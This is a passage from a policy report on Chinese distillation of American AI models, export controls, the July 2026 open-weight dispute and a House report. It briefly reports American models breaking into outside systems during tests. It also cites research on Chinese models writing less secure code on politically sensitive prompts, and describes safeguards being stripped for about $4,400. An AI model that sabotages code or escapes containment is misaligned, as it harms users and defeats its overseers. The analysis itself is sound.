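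These are probably overestimates of the usable data. An exchange includes the request as well as the answer, and long programming sessions resend much of the same text with each request. If each exchange yielded only 2,000 usable tokens, Alibaba would have collected about 300 billion, or 2% of the corpus.

A whole training corpus is a poor comparison, though, because laboratories use data differently at different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of ordinary text. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next and needs far less data, it learns from worked examples of the tasks its developer wants it to do. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens, so DeepSeek's exchanges would come to between 8% and 19% of that set. Even on the low assumption of 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's would be 15 times its size.

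A model that has never produced a sound solution to a hard kind of problem gets little from practice, since it has no successes to learn from. A few thousand worked solutions can get it to the point where practice helps. AsiaOne gives the example of a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a large Alibaba model further.

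Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a "negligible" effect on its next model and thought a small team had probably been running an experiment. He thought Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough exchanges to improve a model's later training meaningfully. Anthropic's post listed DeepSeek first, which Lambert attributed to the company's fame in the United States. Readers who recognized only DeepSeek would therefore have worried about the company whose exchanges Lambert thought mattered least.

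### Whether distillation explains Chinese progress

Training the same model with and without the distilled answers would measure the effect of distillation directly. Anthropic, which has done its own research on distillation, wrote in September that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. But it gave no figures, so readers cannot tell whether the gain equals two weeks of progress or a year.

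According to AsiaOne, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Mahmood, who works at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, told Congress that such a steady gap would be unlikely if Chinese laboratories were innovating independently. Copying each new American model would produce this pattern, but so would reading American research and repeating the experiments more slowly with fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that many of the most notable innovations have come from the organisations with the most computing power, which could explain a steady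 lag without any copying. Mahmood conceded that the effect of distillation was "hard to estimate".

Chinese firms also had more chips than the formal rules suggested. Since November 2023, BIS had required licences for sales of advanced chips to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. In May 2025, the Trump administration said that it would not enforce a broader Biden-era rule on chip exports, which left it unclear for about a year whether these sales still needed a licence. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked firms abroad in that time, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the sales did need one. If the estimate is even roughly right, those chips might explain much of the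 progress that Anthropic attributes to distillation.

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation is losing importance because the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. The attempts must come from the model in training, so another model's answers cannot replace them. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open research projects have struggled to improve their own models by switching to stronger teachers. He accepts that another model's answers help a good deal when a laboratory enters a field where American models are far ahead, but describes them as the start of a long process. His dismissal of DeepSeek's use of American models in reinforcement learning holds up poorly now. He based it on the very small number of samples, which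 fits the February count much better than the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September.

The best evidence so far that distillation matters to Chinese developers is a delay at Zhipu, which missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. If so, Zhipu had been relying on distillation to some extent. But this is one anonymous account of one model, and the delay had other causes too. In the same week as the report, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three times its size.

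Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distil* predicts that losing distillation altogether would be a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for large technology companies with their own data. That prediction fits the evidence from Zhipu better than the claim that Chinese progress depends on copying. Distillation probably saves some labs months of work, and Anthropic's phrase "in significant part" may be true of them, but Anthropic has not shown that it is true of Chinese AI in general.

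### Whether distillation gets round the controls

Anthropic's claim that extraction at scale requires advanced chips is true of only part of the distillation process. A Chinese laboratory needs little hardware of its own to collect Claude's answers, because Claude runs on chips that Anthropic and its cloud providers control. Training a large model on those answers takes a lot of hardware, and reinforcement learning takes still more.

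Distillation replaces the chips a laboratory would need to generate training data with a large model of its own, because the laboratory can buy Claude's answers instead. Interconnects calls this "a shortcut to more compute". A former Alibaba engineer similarly told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. AsiaOne concludes that the practice could undercut the chip controls. On this reading, Anthropic's disclosures show that a country can restrict chips for years and still supply its rival with much of what the chips would have produced.

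Nvidia has an interest in this conclusion because export controls cost it sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, arguing that they had encouraged China to develop its own chips. The company appears to have taken no public position on distillation. It did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the May 2026 guidance, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

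The reply is that a laboratory with answers from American models and plenty of chips will do better than one with the answers alone. Lambert makes a version of this argument, even though he doubts that distillation explains much. He thinks that blocking distillation completely is almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect. The figures for Alibaba also fit the argument. If distillation were mainly a substitute for chips, we would expect the laboratories with the fewest chips to do the most of it, but the largest campaign that Anthropic has measured came from Alibaba, one of China's biggest cloud companies. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic sees only the use of Claude and a large company can afford more of everything, including distillation.

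Better evidence comes from the rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. The same rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. The sources are again anonymous, but their accounts suggest that a shortage of chips slows even laboratories that distil on a large scale.

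Distillation makes chip controls less effective without making them useless. Anthropic argued in February that distillation is a reason for tighter controls, but that doesn't follow. If a laboratory is getting round a restriction, the natural response is to close the way round, and American developers can do much of that themselves. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards were too strong, and turned to an older Claude model and another company's model instead. That episode has little to do with chips, but it supports common standards among American developers, since a laboratory will go wherever the defences are weakest.

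In its September chapter on distillation, Anthropic describes the campaigns and its defences, but makes no request about chips and does not repeat the argument that distillation reinforces the case for export controls. It even mentions that distillation lets laboratories acquire abilities with a fraction of the computing power, which is the premise of the rival argument. Anthropic had not changed its mind, since its May paper, *2028*, had set out its requests on chips at length. But the omission makes the September chapter a better source for a legislator than the February post, because it presents the evidence without a disputed conclusion.

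### Officials repeat the claims

The first official uses of the disclosures added little to them. On 16 April 2026, Mahmood testified before the House committee that had received OpenAI's memo. His account of distillation relied on that memo and on Anthropic's post. He added that "independent reporting" had corroborated the claims about DeepSeek's R1, but one of the two articles he cited reported that OpenAI was investigating, and the other quoted the White House's AI adviser, who was also among the accusers. His best independent evidence was that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT, which anyone could check. But a model can also pick up that habit from ChatGPT answers posted online.

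Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a more careful account six days later. She explained that distillation is "not inherently nefarious" (Toner, 2026). Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way, and academics routinely distil companies' models for research. A law against all distillation would therefore catch many people nobody considers a threat.

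On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the heads of federal agencies in a memo that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. The memo named no companies, according to Defense One (2026), and did not release the information. The government promised to share what it knew with American developers and help them coordinate. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported in *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

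According to ASIS, Kratsios also raised a concern of his own, writing that distillation lets foreign developers undo the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Anthropic's February post had warned about biological weapons, hacking and surveillance. The administration had taken up the companies' complaint and added one of its own political priorities.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, did not expect the plan to frighten Chinese laboratories. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing. When Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but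 made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports.

### Officials go beyond the companies

From July, officials made claims that the companies had not published. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had trained models on servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, some perhaps obtained through Thailand. He did not explain how the government had reached these conclusions (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

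In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory that is the fullest official account of Chinese distillation. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. They list the American models that each company copied, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

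Some of the advisory's information must have come from outside Anthropic. The company's September report does not accuse StepFun, and Anthropic could not have known from its own records that Moonshot used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. Other developers might have supplied the information, or the agencies might have collected it themselves. Readers cannot tell which from the advisory's account of who was responsible. The advisory is also less precise about scale than Anthropic's reports, referring to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" without counts for each laboratory.

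The advisory's dates are inconsistent, which is one reason not to treat it as confirmation. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, after that period ended and months after DeepSeek first released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and given the wrong dates, but a careful check should have caught this.

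The agencies also repeat the claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have much effect on K3. Anthropic's September case study of Moonshot describes the use of its Opus models and does not mention Fable, although the company says elsewhere in the report that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. The agencies may know something that Anthropic chose not to publish, but neither they nor Anthropic have explained the basis for the claim about K3.

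The advisory's strongest claim is that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". It cites the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as support. But a laboratory can put great effort into something that helps it only a little, so the advisory's argument has the same gap as Anthropic's in February. Officials added new allegations, and probably new information, but almost no evidence that outsiders can check.

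They were also slower to adopt Anthropic's conclusion than its findings. The advisory recommends three immediate actions to American companies: detect suspicious use, subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, and share intelligence. Export controls are not among them. BIS tightened access to chips abroad in May and November, but it may have had separate reasons for doing so, as it did when it allowed the H200 sales. Nothing in the public record shows that the distillation disclosures caused these restrictions.

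### Bills and sanctions

Congress moved faster on penalties for distillation. On 22 April, the day before Kratsios's memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection. The bill would require the government to assess attacks on American models, publish a list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. ASIS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic executives both reported distillation from China to the committee, although it is unclear whether they did so before the vote.

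The bill could give company disclosures legal force. Critics cited in the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) object that it relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, which are private contracts the company can rewrite at any time. They also warn that the public list could rest on AI companies' disclosures without independent verification. They would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and require the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation.

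Both changes would improve the bill. As it stands, a developer could write the rule, report the violation and supply the evidence, and the government would then punish a competitor. That comes closer to regulatory capture than anything in the dispute over the November 2025 espionage report, even if every accusation is true. The evidence summary would also help the companies, because Beijing would find it harder to dismiss accusations that outsiders had checked.

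A second, narrower bill appeared in October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help American companies counter distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Such guidance suits the evidence better than sanctions do, since it would be useful whether distillation explains most of China's progress or only a little.

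Neither proposal had produced sanctions by the autumn. The strongest existing tool is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. As of mid-October, the government had not added any company to it for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an article in a Brown University student journal, was still urging the government to use the list and Congress to pass the April bill. It begins with the incidents in which American companies' own models broke into outside systems during tests, and asks how to keep AI safe and under human control. Hansen proposes first punishing Chinese laboratories for distillation, which she argues would give the United States time to develop its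 models safely. Neither the list nor the bill would have affected the tests in which the American models escaped. One student's article is slight evidence about Congress, but it shows how easily an argument that starts from an alignment failure can lead to a remedy aimed at China.

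## Open-weight models and the dispute of July 2026

Many of the Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude publish their own models' weights, so an American business can run those models on its own servers without paying anyone in China. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking of models for web programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Its success revived an argument in Washington about whether American companies should use such models at all, and companies that had published similar evidence about hostile states took different sides.

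### Reports of a crackdown

The White House had already signalled that it might act. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* quoted a senior official describing "plenty of ongoing work" beyond Trump's June executive order on testing. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described measures that officials had considered the year before. The Commerce Department discussed putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. Security agencies discussed an advisory to discourage companies from using the laboratories' models. The White House discussed an order that would have made any American company hosting a Chinese model vouch for its security and take responsibility for any breach that followed.

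Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all of these efforts, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication that summarized the Axios article. By July, some of those officials had left. One source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies brought officials a proposal to ban open-source models.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. According to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI游说美国限制中国开源模型，黄仁勋马斯克公开反对* (2026), the New York Times had a similar account from five people, but the lobbying it described concerned Chinese models. OpenAI told Axios that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI did not explain how the framework would treat open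 models.

The reporting is good evidence that both companies warned officials about the technology. Only the unnamed source describes the further step of asking for a ban, and PPC Land's summary does not name the laboratories that asked. The briefings left no public record that could settle the matter.

### The letter of 24 July

On Friday 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter urging American policymakers to support open-weight models. Microsoft organised it, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the original 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta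 back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, described the three as the closed-model leaders that would gain most from a crackdown.

OpenAI was missing from the letter's signatories for less than a day. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), datelined 24 July and published the next day, lists it among 32 signatories, so OpenAI probably signed on the evening of the 24th. Google had signed by 26 July, when IT之家's *AI开源公开信签署企业增至50家，包含谷歌、AMD等* (2026) counted 50. PPC Land counted 77 at about the time of Amodei's reply on 27 July, and Willison counted 235 on 2 August. The later copy of the letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has about 270 signatories. One of them is Interconnects, where Nathan Lambert published his doubts about the importance of distillation.

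The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" deserve a targeted response, so OpenAI and Google could sign without withdrawing their February complaints.

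The letter does not mention China, although Chinese models had caused the dispute, but its case is still patriotic, based on American leadership and sovereignty. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, openly compared the United States with other countries in a post accompanying a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. He complained that foreign laboratories face fewer restrictions on training data and asked for American policy to reduce the difference, according to KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race*. The same rivalry with China can therefore be used to argue for limits on open models or for fewer rules on the companies that make them.

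### Attackers and defenders

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but disagreed about whether openness makes AI safer.

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They also argue that many teams can then find and repair flaws. Amodei thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more than defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

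These arguments are mostly about different dangers. The letter's passage on defenders concerns hacking, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it, and the letter never mentions biology. Amodei's example does not show that attackers have the advantage in hacking, and his company had argued in November 2025 that Claude's abilities were crucial for cyber defence. Both sides could be right about their own examples, in which case a policy for open weights would have to treat biological and cyber abilities differently.

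Even for hacking, the advantage depends on who gets a new model first. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A defender with access to the best closed models could use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers had an open model of similar strength. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had this opportunity with Mythos Preview. A small hospital or water company without such access did not, and would soon face attackers with the open model. The letter is most convincing on behalf of defenders like these, although better access to closed models would also help them.

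### Whether anyone can recall a model

Everyone in the dispute agrees that a developer cannot recall published weights. The signatories concede that the developer loses control of the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei adds that safeguards are difficult to apply to an open model and that nobody can monitor its use.

A government can have a closed model withdrawn after its release. In June, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). The administration could not have done the same with Kimi K3, because anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

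This difference matters for alignment failure as well as misuse. If a closed model turns out to delete its users' data, its developer can replace it for everyone at once, whereas every operator of an open model has to replace its own copy, and some will never hear of the problem. But researchers can examine an open model more thoroughly, and the signatories warn that closed models may "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". That is the letter's best argument about alignment, because researchers need to repeat each other's experiments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

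The signatories and Amodei draw opposite conclusions from the fact that released weights cannot be withdrawn. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which implies waiting for evidence of harm before restricting a model. Amodei wants testing before release. His position is stronger for the most capable models, because restricting them after the harm is clear would be too late. The signatories' approach is reasonable for weaker models, which Amodei would exempt from testing.

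### Whether a ban would stop bad actors

Amodei's main objection to a ban was that it would apply to the wrong people. Officials were reportedly considering barring American businesses from using Chinese models, but Amodei argued that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ransomware gang would download the same weights from a server abroad. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

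The argument holds for criminals and foreign spies. Sanctions on the developer did no better in the case of Zhipu, which was already on the Entity List when it released a model in 2026 that an American standards agency called the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking. The listing may have cut off Zhipu's access to American technology, but it did not stop the release.

Amodei did not consider harm to the businesses themselves. A company that builds on a foreign model might get insecure code from it or come to depend on a supplier that answers to the Chinese government. Those were the concerns of the congressional investigation that reported in November.

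### Amodei's three measures

In place of a ban, Amodei asked for three things:

- The US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling and other ways round the controls.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, whether or not the laboratories responsible publish their weights.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

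Anthropic had asked for the first two in its May paper but had requested nothing about alignment failure. The third would cover alignment directly. It appears in a statement about national security, whose first concern is authoritarian governments, so it is some evidence that the security framing can bring alignment into policy. But Amodei gives alignment only a few words. He explains at length how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and does not describe how a model might act against its user or what an alignment test would measure.

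Axios and Fortune also left out the reference to alignment. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* lists the third measure as "mandatory safety testing", and Forlini's account in Fortune is similar. Amodei himself omitted alignment when he summarised the three measures at the end.

Mandatory testing would have to cover Chinese developers too, and Amodei accepts that this requires the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks agreement may be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. Without it, Western governments can test a Chinese model only after its release, so fast testing can warn customers away from the model but cannot prevent the release. Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* reports that American and British testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days. CAISI had also tested DeepSeek's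 R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

The design of the test would matter even more. Amodei wrote that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, and that the question should not "be decided in advance". If examiners test an open model with its safeguards in place, it could pass, and a user could then remove the safeguards. If examiners remove the safeguards first, any open model with strong enough hacking abilities would fail, and the testing rule would become a ban on the most capable open models. Amodei mentions research on training methods that might avoid this choice, but sets no pass mark and does not say what should happen to a model that fails. Until a law answers those questions, critics who suspect regulatory capture have reason to be concerned, even though Anthropic opposes an explicit ban.

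### Evidence or business model

Companies with the most evidence of misuse should have been the most worried about open weights if that evidence determined their views. If commercial interests determined their views instead, the companies that sell access to closed models should have been the most worried, and those that sell chips or cloud computing the least worried.

| Company | Misuse reporting | Open-weight releases | Sales of chips or computing power | Position in July 2026 |
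|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regular reports on Claude | None | None | Did not sign; opposes a ban and wants capable models tested |
| OpenAI | Regular reports on its models | Some, but its leading models are closed | None | Absent at first; signed by 25 July |
| Google | Regular reports, including on Gemini | The Gemma models; Gemini is closed | Rents out its own chips through its cloud | Absent at first; signed by 26 July |
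| Microsoft | Reports on hackers' use of AI | The Phi models | Rents out computing power through its cloud | Original signatory and organiser |
| Meta | Has reported on covert influence operations on its social networks | Llama and Muse Glimmer | None of significance | Original signatory |
| Nvidia | No comparable series | The Nemotron models | The leading seller of AI chips | Original signatory |

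On the first day, a company's business model predicted its position slightly better than whether it published misuse reports. The three companies that did not sign the letter were the three that sell leading closed models of their own. They also publish misuse reports, and the two traits are connected because a company can monitor only models that run on its own servers. Microsoft has reported on state hackers' use of AI since 2024, but it organised the letter, and it rents computing power to customers who run open models. CrowdStrike, which publishes threat reports and sells no frontier model, also signed on the first day, and Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, soon followed. So knowing a lot about attackers does not by itself make a company want limits on open weights.

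OpenAI's case shows a weakness in the business explanation. On 25 July, 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, wrote that OpenAI was refusing to sign to defend its commercial barriers as it prepared to sell shares to the public. OpenAI signed within hours of the article, if it had not done so already. Three days later, Forlini attributed OpenAI's opposition to a ban to another business interest, which was to stop the government from deciding which models companies may offer. Both explanations are plausible, but if business interests can explain both signing and refusing to sign, they are not much help in predicting what a company will do. Neither OpenAI's business nor its evidence of misuse changed between Friday and Saturday, but public pressure grew, which may be why it signed.

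Commercial interest explains Nvidia's position better. 吕 reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, and Forlini notes that open models create customers for its chips while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rely less on Nvidia. Meta can use free models to weaken competitors that charge for theirs. Forlini also thinks some of the companies' concern was probably genuine.

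Six companies are far too few to establish a cause. If exactly three of the six share a randomly chosen characteristic, there is a 1 in 20 chance that those three are the original absentees, and a 1 in 10 chance that they are either the absentees or the other three. A commentator who tried ten such characteristics could expect about one to fit the split by chance. The final division is even less informative. Five of the six signed, so anything unique to Anthropic, such as its lawsuit against the Pentagon, would match the division perfectly.

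The comparison shows that publishing misuse reports does not commit a company to opposing open weights, and that releasing an open model did not make OpenAI or Google sign on the first day. A signature is also a poor measure of what a company wants. OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not, but both had complained about distillation, publicly opposed a ban and wanted the government to evaluate new models. A better study would use the positions companies took in private before July and look for cases where a company's evidence supported one policy but a different policy would have been more profitable.

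### What the government did next

The administration had considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open-weight models but backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House's framework for voluntary testing explicitly did not restrict open models after release. Officials were still negotiating limits on access and government purchases separately. Meanwhile, Congress took up a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

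The House investigation continued throughout the dispute. The chairmen of the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China had opened it in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites growing concern about distillation as part of the background. The companies' February disclosures about Chinese laboratories had become part of the case for investigating those laboratories' American customers. The committees added the delivery company DoorDash in July, the same month the company signed the open letter.

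### The House report of November 2026

The committees published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. Its model for the danger is Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America until Congress paid $5 billion to "rip and replace" it along with equipment from another Chinese firm, ZTE. The House Homeland Security Committee sets out five findings, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

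| Finding | Main evidence | Role of company disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight models are common in the American economy, and their use is hard to track | Answers and documents from the companies; a 41% share of downloads from the leading repository in the past year | Large: the customers described their own use |
| Price, flexibility and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and no American open model competes | A ranking that placed the best American open model tenth, behind six Chinese ones | Some: companies also told the committees why they chose the models |
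| Much apparent Chinese progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms sell Chinese laboratories training data | The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI; a Forbes report of about $500 million a year in data sales | Indirect: the agencies do not reveal how much came from American developers |
| Beijing promotes open models to make other countries dependent on them | Chinese policy documents, research from a state academy and records of state support | Little |
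| Risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss differences in the models' behaviour | Outside research on insecure code; government and company assessments of Zhipu's newest model | Partial: an unnamed American developer compared it with Mythos Preview |

The first finding has the best support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and this became public only after an independent developer noticed. The companies had little reason to exaggerate their dependence on China, so their disclosures are more convincing than a developer's account of its competitors. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the committees call them "illustrative,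 not exhaustive". The download figure covers far more users, but many people download a model only to try it.

DoorDash's and Airbnb's use of Chinese models does not yet resemble the use of Huawei equipment on thousands of radio towers. DoorDash said it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of these models, which is embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could abandon most other uses almost immediately. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither company had paid Chinese developers anything, and that the committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep it if Beijing restricts later versions. Dependence could still grow, especially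 where models are hidden inside other products.

The third finding repeats the disputed claim that much of China's progress depends on distillation. The committees rely mainly on the agencies' September advisory for this claim, so they add official support but little evidence of their own.

The evidence for the fifth finding is more serious. The unnamed developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners five months earlier. The committees also cite CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which called the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. That assessment supports the general concern independently of the developer, though not the exact comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that removing the model's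 safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind. But a five-month gap is within the range the British institute estimated in July, so it confirms that estimate more than it reveals a sudden change.

Most of this danger comes from attackers, who would have the model whether or not Airbnb used Qwen. The chairmen mention an attack on several South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. A rule for American customers would not have prevented that attack. Amodei's objection to the July proposals also applies here.

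The other evidence for the fifth finding describes something closer to alignment failure. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This is sabotage if the developer planned it, but it could also be an unintended effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects. In that case it is an alignment failure, since neither the developer nor the user wanted bad code. The committees attribute the risk in Chinese models to the priorities of people who "answer to Beijing", but their concern that ordinary tests may miss such behaviour would apply equally to an American model.

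### The recommendations

The report makes 12 recommendations in five groups: building an American alternative, knowing which models are in use, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, punishing illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. The main proposals, as Bot Mutiny and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describe them, include:

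- an American initiative to develop open-weight models
- a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product
- a bar on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models

The prohibition is much narrower than the general ban that companies feared in July. An American open-weight initiative is close to what the letter's signatories requested, and penalties for extraction are close to Amodei's second measure. The bill of materials addresses a problem the investigation found, Anysphere's undisclosed use of a Moonshot model. If it covered every model, it would also help with alignment failure, because a customer who learns that a model has a dangerous fault needs to know which products use that model.

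The proposals least resemble Amodei's third measure, which was to test all sufficiently capable models, including for alignment. The closest proposal is to evaluate Chinese models, but that would leave out the American models that had broken into real systems that summer.

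## Partnerships with government and what they cost developers

While Congress investigated Chinese models, the US government dealt with American ones mainly through voluntary partnerships. Developers gave agencies information and early access to models, and promised to supervise themselves. Only some of these arrangements cover alignment failure:

| Partnership | What developers provide | Misuse | Alignment failure |
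|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | Early copies of misuse reports and warnings about attackers | Yes | No |
| Testing by the US institute, CAISI | New models and their safeguards before release | Yes | Not in the terms Anthropic has published |
| Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute | The same | Yes | Yes, in some of its tests |
| Project Glasswing | A model with strong hacking abilities, for defenders | Yes | Only indirectly |
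| White House Accord | Internal controls, safety teams and outside audits | Yes | Yes, by name |

### Sharing intelligence and testing models

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) sets out the company's side of the first two arrangements. Anthropic promised to show officials its threat intelligence reports before publication, and to tell them quickly about serious misuse or jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. If it kept the first promise, officials saw the September misuse report before the public did. Anthropic did not offer them a veto, but the government would know in advance if the company planned to publish a case that embarrassed an American agency.

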